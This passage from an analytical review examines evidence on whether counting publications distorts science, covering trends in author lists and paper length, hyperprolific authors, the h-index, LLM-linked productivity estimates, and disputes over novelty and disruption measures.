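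The evidence for haste is the strongest, because it includes a measure of quality that doesn't depend on readers and a comparison group with little reason to hurry. It probably applies to other fields where several teams pursue the same result, such as the sequence of a gene. Fear of a rival should matter less in sociology or history, where two people rarely write the same study, although the survey experiment suggests that hurrying in response to competition isn't unique to structural biology. The evidence on risk comes from narrower groups, except for the study by Tripodi and colleagues, which covered 15 disciplines but only at American universities that grant doctorates. The studies of tenure also leave out everyone who failed to get it, and none of these comparisons looks separately at postdocs on short contracts, who have the most to lose from a short publication list.

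## A century of publication records: output, paper length and the h-index

If researchers have spent decades adapting to publication metrics, their papers should have changed. Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, looked for such changes in a Microsoft database of more than 120 million papers. Most of their results cover only the 22 million papers with a digital identifier and at least five references, because the full database also contains news items and letters.

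### Longer author lists and shorter papers

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 1.41 (1900) | 4.51 (2014) |
| Pages per paper | 14.4 (1950) | 8.4 (2014) |
| Share of papers with at least one self-citation | 3.67% (1950) | 8.29% (2014) |
| Papers in a researcher's first ten years | 1.55 (started in 1950) | 4.05 (started in 2000) |

Fire and Guestrin interpret the trends as an example of Goodhart's law. In their view, researchers produce more papers by making them shorter and sharing them among more authors, so paper and citation counts are no longer good measures. They acknowledge that other factors may also have influenced the trends.

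Those other factors could explain much of the decline in length. The average paper had already shrunk to 10.1 pages by 1990, so more than two thirds of the decline since 1950 came before Australia began paying for papers and before Hirsch proposed the h-index. American universities were counting publications much earlier, so the timing doesn't rule out an effect of incentives, but papers shortened faster when fewer institutions relied on metrics. Page counts also depend on print size and on how much material journals move into online supplements, so a shorter paper doesn't necessarily contain less research. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*, a study of former trainees of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, cites reports that the amount of data in a typical biology article has increased.

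Self-citation can rise even if researchers become no more inclined to cite themselves. If each reference had a 1% chance of pointing to earlier work by one of the paper's authors, about 10% of papers with ten references would contain a self-citation, compared with about 22% of papers with 25 references. Reference lists grew a great deal over the period, and longer author lists also make it more likely that someone on the paper has written something relevant. The Italian promotion rule is better evidence of strategic self-citation because it gave some researchers a stronger reason than others to cite themselves.

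Fire and Guestrin also found that the number of citations a paper received within five years correlated with its number of references (0.48), authors (0.22) and pages (0.13). Researchers who wanted citations therefore had some reason to write longer papers, yet papers got shorter. The shortening fits better with researchers wanting to publish more papers, or with journals trying to save space.

Two other results seem to be weaker evidence of decay than Fire and Guestrin suggest. They found that 72% of papers published in 2009 had no citations after five years, excluding self-citations, and suggest that researchers may be publishing poorer papers to raise their totals. But the share of uncited papers had been falling. They also point out that the number of papers in top-quarter journals more than doubled between 1999 and 2016, to almost 1.2 million. The number in second-quarter journals grew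 slightly faster, from about 229,000 to 555,000, so the growth in top journals did not come at the expense of the next tier. Publishing in a top-quarter journal is still a poor mark of distinction, since 51% of all journal papers appeared in one in 2016.

### Papers per researcher

Three years earlier, Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, had followed individual careers and reached a very different conclusion. Because many scientists share a name and are hard to tell apart in the records, Fanelli and Larivière studied only authors with three or more initials, who rarely have a namesake. Their sample contained 41,427 researchers in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand who first published between 1900 and 1998 and were still publishing about fifteen years later. They counted each researcher's publications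 in those first fifteen years.

The number of papers per researcher rose, as in Fire and Guestrin's data, but the number of co-authors rose faster. When Fanelli and Larivière divided each researcher's papers by the average number of co-authors, output was highest in the first half of the century and declined overall. After 1980 it was flat or falling in most disciplines. Researchers who started in 1998 also had about two fewer first-author papers than those who started in 1950. Fanelli and Larivière concluded that the belief that salami-sliced and trivial papers are flooding the literature is probably wrong or at least exaggerated. They argue that if researchers have responded to pressure, it has mainly been by collaborating more, which lengthens everyone's publication list with little extra work. Leibel's more recent data on science, engineering and health are consistent with these findings.

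Dividing by the average number of co-authors differs from fractional counting. If a researcher writes one paper alone and another with eight colleagues, fractional counting gives her 1 + 1/9, or 1.11 papers. Her papers have five authors on average, so dividing two papers by that average gives only 0.4. The gap widens when a researcher's team sizes vary more, so the spread of very large collaborations could have lowered Fanelli and Larivière's figure even if fractional output had held steady. Their count of first-author papers avoids this problem and also shows no general rise, so the main result is fairly safe.

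They left out everyone who stopped publishing within the fifteen years, including anyone the pressure drove out. This probably strengthens their case, because if universities had been demanding more and more papers, the researchers who kept publishing should have produced more.

First-author output tripled after the 1980s in Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Italy, against the general trend. Fanelli and Larivière think researchers in southern Europe were moving from national journals, which the database often missed, to international journals in English. This move could itself be a response to evaluation, such as Spain's salary supplements, but it would raise the number of indexed papers even if nobody wrote more.

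The EMBL study found a similar pattern among researchers trained at one laboratory. Each of its three cohorts averaged 3.6 articles per person, while the average number of authors per article more than doubled between 1995 and 2020. The later cohorts had fewer first-author articles than the earliest.

### Computer science since 2010

The newest researchers in Fanelli and Larivière's study started in 1998, so it misses the recent surge in computer science. In *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019) found that the number of authors at the field's top venues was growing 50% faster than the number of publications. Li, Niu and colleagues (*Behind the Paper Explosion*, 2026) extended the record to 2025 with data from arXiv, the field's main preprint server, and from conference submissions and formal publications.

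Their calculation rests on an identity. Let P be the number of papers in a year, A the number of people who wrote at least one of them, and H the total number of names on all the papers. The average author then appears on W = H/A papers, and the average paper has n = H/P authors. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{W}{n} = \frac{H/A}{H/P} = \frac{P}{A} = Q.$$

Q is the number of papers per author, which equals the average fractional output because each paper counts as one unit of credit shared among its authors.

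Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the average number of papers per author (W) rose from 1.54 to 2.36, and the average number of authors per paper (n) rose from 2.64 to 4.75. Average fractional output (W/n) therefore fell from 0.58 to 0.50. At these rates, a thousand authors would have produced 583 papers in the earlier period and 497 in the later one, a drop of 15%, even though the average author's name appeared on about 50% more papers.

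Since P = A × Q, the logarithm of the growth in papers is the sum of the logarithms of the growth in authors and in papers per author. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, received 23.9 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2017, from 25.0 times as many authors. On a log scale, growth in authors accounts for 101.4% of the growth in submissions, a share above 100% because submissions per author fell slightly. For computer science preprints, the share due to authors was 106% over the whole period and 99% between 2022 and 2025, after the release of ChatGPT.

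These percentages don't explain why the number of authors grew. Suppose ten researchers each write one paper a year alone, and later each writes two a year, each with a different student. The number of papers rises from 10 to 20 and the number of authors from 10 to 30. The decomposition attributes all of the growth in papers to the number of authors, although the ten researchers doubled their output. Li and colleagues got nearly the same answer when they counted only first authors. That would rule out this explanation if the senior researchers were the first authors, but not if the students were, as is common in computer science. Some of the new authors did contribute very little each. In 2025, about 90% of authors credited with less than a quarter of a paper had only one paper, which had at least five authors.

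The average also hides a large turnover.

| Authors of computer science preprints | Number | Fractional output, 2021 | Fractional output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 |
| Published in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | – |
| New after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 |
| Returned after a gap | 36,574 | – | 0.493 |

Authors who published in both years raised their output by 41%. But average output across all authors fell by 1%, because two thirds of the authors in 2025 were newcomers, who wrote about a third as much as the continuing authors. Most newcomers were probably not new to research, since about three quarters of those who joined arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere.

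The 41% rise among authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 looks like the best evidence in the publication record that individual researchers have started to write more, but part of it may be ordinary career progress. A doctoral student in 2021 who still publishes in 2025 may now supervise students and co-author their papers. Comparing this rise with the one for authors who published in both 2017 and 2021 would show how much of it is new.

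The gains were very uneven. Li and colleagues grouped researchers by their output in 2018–2020 and followed those who published in both 2021 and 2025. Inequality rose within every group. Among the 5% who had written the most first-author papers, average first-author output rose by about a third and the 90th percentile by two thirds, but the median stayed at two papers a year. A hiring committee that raised its expectations in line with the average would be asking for more than the typical researcher achieved, even in this group. Li and colleagues suggest that unequal access to AI tools, or unequal skill in using them, might explain the gaps, but they measured neither.

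### Looking for sliced studies

If slicing had become much more common, one would expect output per author to have risen, and it mostly hasn't. But flat output doesn't show how much slicing goes on. A researcher who once wrote two full papers a year and now spends half her time on grant applications can still publish two by splitting one study. Fanelli and Larivière acknowledge that a growing workload could have held output down, but reply that this would be compatible with more slicing only if scientists were publishing fewer papers and putting less into each one. That could be true, given how much time applications take. Slicing may also have been common from the start, in which case a flat trend would not be reassuring.

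Detecting slicing directly means showing that two papers came from one study. The shared grant numbers that Budd and Stewart used can't establish that. The applicants' own reports in Bornmann and Daniel's study can, but they cover only 96 people and rely on their honesty. Software could search for papers with overlapping authors, similar methods and similar wording, but it would miss authors who rewrite the text thoroughly, and it would flag many research groups that legitimately publish a series of papers from one large survey.

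A person would then have to read each pair and decide whether the results belonged together, which is often a matter of opinion. A clinical trial may report its main outcome in one paper and its effect on quality of life in another because different doctors need each result. Researchers could also split results this way to lengthen their publication lists, and the papers would look the same in either case. Any estimate of how common slicing is will therefore depend heavily on how the readers judge such cases.

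### Hyperprolific authors

Average output per author has stayed flat, but a few people publish far more than that. A common threshold for calling an author hyperprolific is a paper every five days, or about 73 a year. Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack reported in 2018 that thousands of scientists had reached that rate. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) covers the 87,137 papers that 11 leading AI conferences published between 2014 and 2023. It uses a lower threshold, calling an author prolific if they had at least five papers at one conference in one year.

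At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, more than 250 of the 13,000 authors, or roughly 2%, reached that number. Some authors have had more than 20 papers in a single year at CVPR, the main computer vision conference. The most prolific author of 2023 had over 80 papers across the 11 conferences, enough to count as hyperprolific on those papers alone. At CVPR 2023, 1% of the authors were named on more than half of the papers.

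That last figure may overstate the concentration, because it includes any paper with at least one prolific author. If every such paper had six authors, one of them prolific, fractional counting would give the prolific authors a sixth of half the papers, or about 8%. By fractional counting, Li and colleagues' figures imply that the 0.8% of computer science authors credited with more than four papers in 2025 accounted for about 11% of the field's preprints, which is still a large share for so few people. Azad and Banu's threshold of five papers also gets easier to reach as a conference grows, so the number of prolific authors would rise somewhat even if each author's share of the programme stayed the same.

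Medicine has similar authors. Wager, Singhvi and Kleinert (2015), in *Too much of a good thing?*, examined publications on epilepsy, rheumatoid arthritis and kidney and liver transplants over five years. Of about 164,000 researchers, 99% had fewer than 20 publications, while the most prolific had a median of 93, even excluding letters and editorials. The types of publication varied widely. One prolific author had 32 letters, 22 reviews and a single report of a clinical trial, so a raw count can be a very poor measure of how much research somebody did.

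People disagree about why some authors publish so much. A blog post, *Prolific authors and why they're a problem* (2026), blames the rewards, asking why else anyone would put their name on so many papers. Its author doubts that someone with more than a paper a day can meet the usual medical criteria for authorship, which include being able to vouch for the integrity of the work. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science, evidently shares some of this concern. *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* (Grove, 2026) reports that the company excluded 432 people from its 2025 list of highly cited researchers over extreme levels of publication. It also quotes the opposing view that team science is straining the traditional norms of authorship.

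In AI, a senior researcher with thirty students and postdocs could appear on dozens of papers a year just by supervising all of them. Azad and Banu observe that students and junior researchers do much of the work, and doubt that anyone can contribute substantially to 25 papers at one conference. Both explanations could apply to the same person, because a large lab makes long publication lists possible and whole counting rewards putting the head's name on every paper. Researchers could try to separate the two by asking the co-authors of prolific researchers, in confidence, what the prolific author did on each paper.

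### The h-index and scientific awards

Long author lists also affect the h-index, which credits every co-author with all of a paper's citations. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) tested whether the h-index still identifies the scientists their peers admire. Their study bears on the third claim, that the metrics stop tracking quality.

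Koltun and Hafner took the 1,000 most highly cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics, and calculated each researcher's h-index year by year from two citation databases. As a separate measure, they used awards, such as Nobel Prizes, the Turing Award and membership of national academies. About a quarter of the 4,000 researchers had at least one award. For each year, they ranked the researchers by h-index and by awards and calculated Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

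In physics, the rank correlation (τ) between h-index and scientific awards was between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, but had fallen to 0.00 by 2019. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.34 means that the researcher with the higher h-index also had the better award record in 67% of pairs, while a τ of 0.00 means this was true in only half of them. Across all four fields and both databases, the average τ fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead.

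The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, as members of huge collaborations put their names on hundreds of joint papers. Koltun and Hafner propose an alternative to the h-index, h-frac, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before computing h. Suppose a researcher has papers with 40, 12, 5, 4 and 1 citations, which gives her an h-index of 4. If these papers have 4, 3, 1, 2 and 1 authors, her citations per author are 10, 4, 5, 2 and 1, and her h-frac is 3. The average τ between h-frac and awards was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019, while the h-index's correlation with awards declined.

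The h-index still lost much of its correlation with awards when Koltun and Hafner excluded researchers who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper. The results also held when they gave rare awards more weight, and when they kept only the less cited half of the sample.

The fall to zero in the correlation between h-index and awards in physics probably overstates how much less useful the h-index has become to an ordinary hiring committee. Koltun and Hafner chose their researchers by total citations, and physicists can now enter the top 1,000 mainly through papers with thousands of authors. These physicists have a high h-index but usually no individual prize, and they make up much of the sample. Ordinary applicants for a junior post would have a much wider range of h-indices and include far fewer of these extreme cases. Awards also tend to come late in a career, so they are a poor guide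 to how well the h-index ranks young researchers.

The decline also does not show that anyone was chasing the h-index. Physicists formed collaborations of thousands because they needed that many people to build and run particle detectors, and the collaborations list all of their members as a matter of policy. The h-index ignores the number of authors, so it could have lost its validity simply because that number was growing for other reasons. The decline among researchers in smaller teams is more suggestive, since Fanelli and Larivière think that evaluation is one of the forces behind longer author lists, but Koltun and Hafner did not test why the lists grew.

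H-frac has held up over a period in which hardly anyone used it to hire or promote, so its stability doesn't show how it would fare if committees switched to it. Researchers might leave deserving junior colleagues off their papers, because each additional author would reduce their own share of the credit. Koltun and Hafner found no unreasonable penalty for collaboration, and point out that the physicists with the highest h-frac include prolific collaborators, but those they name average about four to six authors per paper. An experimenter in a collaboration of 3,000 would get one citation's worth of credit from a paper with 3,000 citations, however much of the detector she had built.

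Another variant of the h-index, which scores each paper by its own h-index instead of its citations, may do better still. *Analysis of h-index for research awards* (2023) reports that this variant ranked award winners higher than the traditional indices did in all three fields studied.

### Language models and individual output

Large language models (LLMs) can draft and polish text, so they could increase the number of papers without any change in incentives or in the amount of research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, estimated how much more researchers post after they start using LLMs. They used 2.1 million preprints and a program that flags abstracts whose wording suggests an LLM helped write them. They dated each author's adoption to the month of the first flagged abstract, then compared the author's output before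 and after with that of other authors. Adoption was associated with an increase in output of 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, and 60% on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) object in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this way of dating adoption would produce an increase even if LLMs had no effect. Each paper is another chance of a flag, so authors are more likely to get their first flag in a month when they post many papers.

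A simplified example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an author never uses an LLM and averages one paper a month, posting two papers in half of all months and none in the rest. A faulty detector flags each paper with a probability of 50%. The months before her first flag include only months without a flag, most of which have no papers, so her average in them is only 0.4 papers. After the first flag, months count whether or not they contain a flagged paper, and her average is 1. Her output seems to rise by 150% although nothing has changed. Authors with no flagged paper in the whole period would average 0.4 throughout, so comparing her with them would not remove the false increase. If the detector flagged only one paper in ten, the false increase would be about 12%.

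Renault and colleagues confirmed the problem in a simulation and in three placebo tests on real preprint data. They assigned flags to papers at random, flagged papers that contained neutral keywords, and applied the method to years before ChatGPT existed. In each test, output appeared to rise after the first flag. *PNAS* has published the comment, according to Université Paris-Saclay.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues reply that the bias is mathematically possible but doesn't prove that LLMs have no effect. They argue that the placebo test is biased towards the real effect, so a similar-looking result is not evidence against that effect. They also say their original article warned against reading the size of the increase as causal.

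Their first point is correct, since a biased method can still measure something real. The objection to the placebo is reasonable for flags assigned at random in recent years, because if LLMs made some authors more productive, those authors would post more papers and so collect more random flags. It is harder to see how the objection could apply to the years before ChatGPT, when there was no such effect. The 36% to 60% estimates are therefore unreliable, though the true effect could still be considerable. Li and colleagues' 41% rise among continuing authors avoids this bias because they did not use a detector to assign dates, but for the same reason it can't show how much of the rise came from LLMs. A better estimate would come from giving randomly chosen researchers earlier access to the tools and counting what each group publishes.

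## Whether counting papers makes research less novel

Researchers who publish at a steady rate could still be choosing safer problems than they used to. Several groups have tried to measure how novel papers are, using the chemicals they mention, the journals they cite, or the way later papers cite them. Researchers who keep returning to what their field already knows may miss discoveries elsewhere, so these results bear on the fourth claim, that researchers discover less than they otherwise would have.

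### Safe and risky projects in biomedical chemistry

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used 6.5 million abstracts that the US National Library of Medicine had labelled with the chemicals they concern. They built a network that links two chemicals once an article mentions both. Chemicals that often appear together form clusters, which correspond roughly to subfields.

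They then classified the links in each year's new articles into five strategies. A jump involves a chemical nobody had studied before. A new link joins two known chemicals for the first time, and a repeated link joins two that earlier articles had joined. New and repeated links can either stay within a cluster or bridge two.

| Type | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Mean citations per article after three years | Chance of publication at which the project pays as well as a repeat with a 60% chance |
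|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 85.8% | 8.38 | 60% |
| New | 12.4% | 11.00 | 46% |
| Jump | 1.8% | 12.90 | 39% |

To compare average citations, Foster and colleagues classified whole articles. An article with at least one new chemical counts as a jump, and one with a new link but no new chemical counts as new. Jumps get about 54% more citations than repeats, so a scientist who wants citations should attempt a jump only if it is at least 65% as likely to succeed as a repeat. Foster and colleagues think risky projects succeed less often than that, which would make repeating the better choice for most careers, but they couldn't check because failed projects don't produce articles. If a committee counts papers instead of citations, a jump is worth no more than a repeat, so the incentive to choose safe projects is stronger, as it would be in Gross and Bergstrom's model.

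The shares in the table exaggerate how rarely scientists try something new. An article about five chemicals, one of them new, contains ten pairs, and only four involve the new chemical. The other six may all be repeats. Foster and colleagues also acknowledge that some links are incidental, because two chemicals can appear in the same abstract even if the study is not about their relationship.

The shares hardly changed between 1983 and 2008. Foster and colleagues interpret this as a growing focus on established knowledge, because the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22 to 188. But most of those possible links are pairs of chemicals that nobody has any reason to study together, and every chemical discovered automatically adds more of them. If the opportunities worth pursuing grew more slowly, scientists may have been about as adventurous in 2008 as in 1983.

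Scientists still take more risks than citations alone would justify, if Foster and colleagues are right about failure rates. Foster and colleagues suggest that some scientists take these risks in the hope of fame. The most cited articles, and articles by winners of 137 prizes, contained new links and jumps more often than usual. That fits this explanation, but prize winners may also have better laboratories, where risky projects are less likely to fail.

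### Unusual combinations of journals

Researchers can also measure novelty from reference lists, which lets them compare all fields. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined about a million articles published in 2001. They called an article novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave it a higher score if the journals were less closely related. For example, an article that cited a journal on insect behaviour and another on telephone networks would score highly if no earlier article had cited both.

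Only 11% of the articles made any new combination. After 14 years, highly novel articles, those in the top 1% of their field for novelty, had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited articles of their field and year. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance of this, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance. The citation counts of highly novel articles also varied more, as one would expect of risky work.

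Highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first three years, and more likely only from the fourth. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to gain an advantage. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals whose impact factors were 18% lower than those of comparable articles, and their extra citations came mainly from other fields.

An assistant professor who publishes steadily for six years writes half of her papers in the last three, so a committee that counts citations at her tenure review will undervalue any highly novel work from those years. The study by Wang and colleagues is good evidence that short-term citation counts and impact factors are biased against novel work. It doesn't show that researchers avoid such work as a result, because it covered articles from a single year and had no group whose incentives changed. Tripodi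 and colleagues, who found more unusual combinations after tenure, come closer to testing that.

Novelty of this kind isn't the same as value. According to *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature* (2025), Uzzi and colleagues found in 2013 that the highest-impact research combined earlier work in both atypical and conventional ways. An unusual pair of journals may also just reflect an irrelevant citation.

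### Attention in large fields

Counting papers could also reduce novelty indirectly, by producing more papers than anyone can read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, propose two ways this might happen. First, overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors tie their work to those and avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new ideas compete for attention, and if too many arrive at once, none gets enough to spread through the field.

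To test this, Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. Electrical and electronic engineering shows the pattern:

| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 1% of papers | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | just over 20% |

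In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changes little from year to year. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. New papers rarely join the list in large fields, and those that do take less than a year to get there, compared with about nine years in a small field. Chu and Evans take this to mean that papers in large fields no longer spread gradually from reader to reader.

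Chu and Evans acknowledge that their data can't rule out other causes. In their supplementary text, they discuss how a young field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one and grow because it works. In that case the established papers would have caused the growth, not the other way round. They found that field size mattered even after they allowed for the passage of time, and that veteran researchers also cited famous papers more when a field was publishing more. These findings help, but search engines that list highly cited papers first could affect veterans too.

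A field can also progress rapidly while its list of most cited papers barely changes. The most cited article in molecular biology has been the same since 1982. It describes a method for measuring the amount of protein in a sample, and biologists cite it because they use the method. Chu and Evans themselves say that the field has hardly been stagnant.

The effect of career metrics depends on how much of the growth in papers the metrics caused. Li and colleagues attributed nearly all of the growth in computer science preprints to an increase in the number of authors. If most of those authors entered the field because of funding for doctoral students and the expansion of science in new countries, large fields would have become crowded even without paper counts.

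Chu and Evans suggest that a widely used measure of novelty could guide evaluations. But a measure like Wang and colleagues' would be easy to manipulate, because a researcher could raise her score by adding one reference to a journal from a distant field.

### The disruption index

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made the best-known claim that science is becoming less novel in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, a 2021 preprint published in *Nature* in 2023. They used the disruption index, or CD index, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it. The idea is that later authors will cite a paper without the work it built on if it makes that work obsolete, and will cite both if it extends that work.

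To calculate the index, take all the papers that appear in the five years after the paper in question. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

$$CD = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}.$$

If six later papers cite a paper but not its references, two cite both, and two cite only the references, the paper's index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If two cite only the paper and six cite both, the index is −0.4. The index runs from −1, for a paper that entirely consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that entirely displaces it.

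Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and found that the average fell in every broad field. The fall was steepest before 1970 for papers and before 1990 for patents. In an analysis that didn't use citations, they also found that the words in titles became less diverse and that titles more often repeated word combinations from earlier ones.

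The index can fall simply because reference lists get longer. Suppose each paper that cites yours has a 3% chance of also citing any particular one of your references. If you cite ten works, about 26% of the papers that cite you will also cite at least one of them. If you cite 30, about 60% will. Leaving out R, your index falls from 0.47 to −0.20 even though your paper's content is the same. Park, Leahey and Funk controlled for the number of references in some of their analyses. Chu and Evans also report that 49% of papers have a positive index in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000, but these percentages are not adjusted for the number of references.

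### Missing references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious objection in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. If a paper has no recorded references, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst and colleagues found that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from a chart in the *Nature* article, though Park, Leahey and Funk had kept them in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

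They checked 100 papers that a different database, SciSciNet, listed as having no references, and 93 of them did have references. They attribute most of the decline to databases getting better at recording references. For example, if 10% of early papers lack recorded references and score 1 while all the others average 0, the overall average is 0.10. If better records cut the 10% to 2%, the average falls to 0.02 without any change in the research.

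Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' data were the problem. About 20% of the items they could match in the critics' sample weren't research. These included editorials, obituaries, book reviews, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, which naturally have no references. The Web of Science, the original study's main database, contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. The original study had already excluded the other three.

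Park and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the critics' preferred data, excluding papers with no references. Average disruptiveness still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They then applied the critics' statistical model, which allows for missing references, to the original data and found that the index fell by 0.082. The average paper scores 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper 0.131, so the fall is nearly as large as the gap between them. They add that the critics had also found a statistically significant decline but hadn't discussed it. With millions of papers, almost any trend is statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more.

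The reply is less convincing when it compares the real citation network with one in which a computer had shuffled the citations at random. Holst and colleagues found the same decline in the shuffled network and concluded that missing references caused it. Park and colleagues responded with a version of the index that leaves out R, which declined in the real network and stayed flat in the shuffled one. But they explain that nearly every paper in the shuffled network then scores about 1, so its average could hardly have fallen. If papers without references were still in the data, the two networks would differ in this way even if missing references explained the whole decline in the real one.

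*Nature* published the critique and the reply together in August 2026. VUB (2026), the critics' university in Brussels, gives the critique's final title as *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, which is milder than the preprint's. In another announcement, VUB still says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, quotes him as saying that the decline "is still there and it is large".

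Park and colleagues also cite nearly 100 studies that found a decline, listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). They helped compile the list, which includes the critique by Holst and colleagues as a supporting study. Many of the studies also use the same few databases, so they aren't 100 independent confirmations. The studies that don't rely on reference lists are more useful. According to the same list, Kedrick and colleagues (2024) found that the turnover of core concepts in physics and the social sciences fell by about 16% between 1965 and 2016. Some studies also found that disruptiveness has risen in young fields such as AI, which would be surprising if the index fell everywhere for purely technical reasons.

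Some decline in the index is probably real, but the original average exaggerates it. It is less clear that a lower index means worse science. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a reassessment in which Newig and colleagues argue that a high score in the social sciences usually reflects relabelled ideas or missing citations rather than a breakthrough.

### AI tools and narrower topics

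Research using AI is a recent example of how scientists can become more successful while their field becomes narrower. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to today's chatbots, and checked the results against experts' judgements. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

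To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper's text into a point in space, with similar papers close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured how widely the points were spread. Batches of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than batches of other papers, and papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Where scientists adopted AI depended on how much data already existed and had almost nothing to do with a topic's popularity or funding.

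The measured gap in output between scientists who use AI and those who don't is probably too large, because someone who writes more papers has more chances to be counted as an AI user. Renault and colleagues found a similar bias in estimates of the effect of chatbots. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for AI users when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this problem, but they say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

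The narrowing was also found by comparing AI papers with other papers, not by comparing science before and after AI. AI papers share a vocabulary, which may make them look more alike than they are. They made up only 0.75% of the papers, so science as a whole would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to write them. Hao and colleagues think this is a danger because AI users are rewarded so well. That is plausible, and a scientist whose promotion depends on paper and citation counts would have reason to move to a subject with plenty of data.

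AI can also open up neglected subjects if it supplies the missing data. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins that had no known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more highly cited. This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, because many papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still be about the same few proteins.

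### Other explanations for the decline

Career metrics don't explain the timing of the decline in disruption well, just as they didn't explain the timing of the shortening of papers. The decline was steepest before 1970 and slowed as the use of metrics spread.

Patents are a better test, since inventors in companies don't need papers or citations to get tenure. In the analysis by Park and colleagues, the index for patents fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010, almost twice the fall for papers over 65 years. Even Holst and colleagues found a smaller decline for patents after their corrections. The main cause seems more likely to be something that affects both universities and companies.

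Research could also become less novel because the problems get harder. If scientists make the easier discoveries first, later work will build on earlier work more often, whatever committees reward. Chu and Evans cite evidence that similar scientific gains now take much more effort and money. However, the same evidence would appear if scientists were crowding into exhausted subjects because those were the safest places to publish, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

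Chu and Evans took their disruption scores from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. Whole counting encourages researchers to add co-authors, so it might also reduce disruption by making teams larger. But adding the name of someone who did no work doesn't change how a team chooses or carries out a project, so metrics could have this effect only if they led researchers to actually work in larger groups. Researchers also form larger groups because equipment is expensive or a problem needs several kinds of expertise.

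Evidence about individual scientists would be a better test of the effect of metrics than these long trends are. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Li, Tessone and Zeng, *Productive scientists are associated with lower disruption in scientific publishing*. This association could arise because writing many papers leaves less time for original ones, but prolific scientists also tend to run large laboratories, which may explain it instead.

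The national payment schemes would allow a more direct test. Researchers could use Wang and colleagues' measure to compare papers published before and after Australia's funding formula began, both from universities and from the hospitals and government laboratories that the formula did not cover. If novelty fell at the universities but held steady elsewhere, that would be much stronger evidence than any of the long-term declines that counting papers makes research less novel.

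## Evaluating researchers without counting papers

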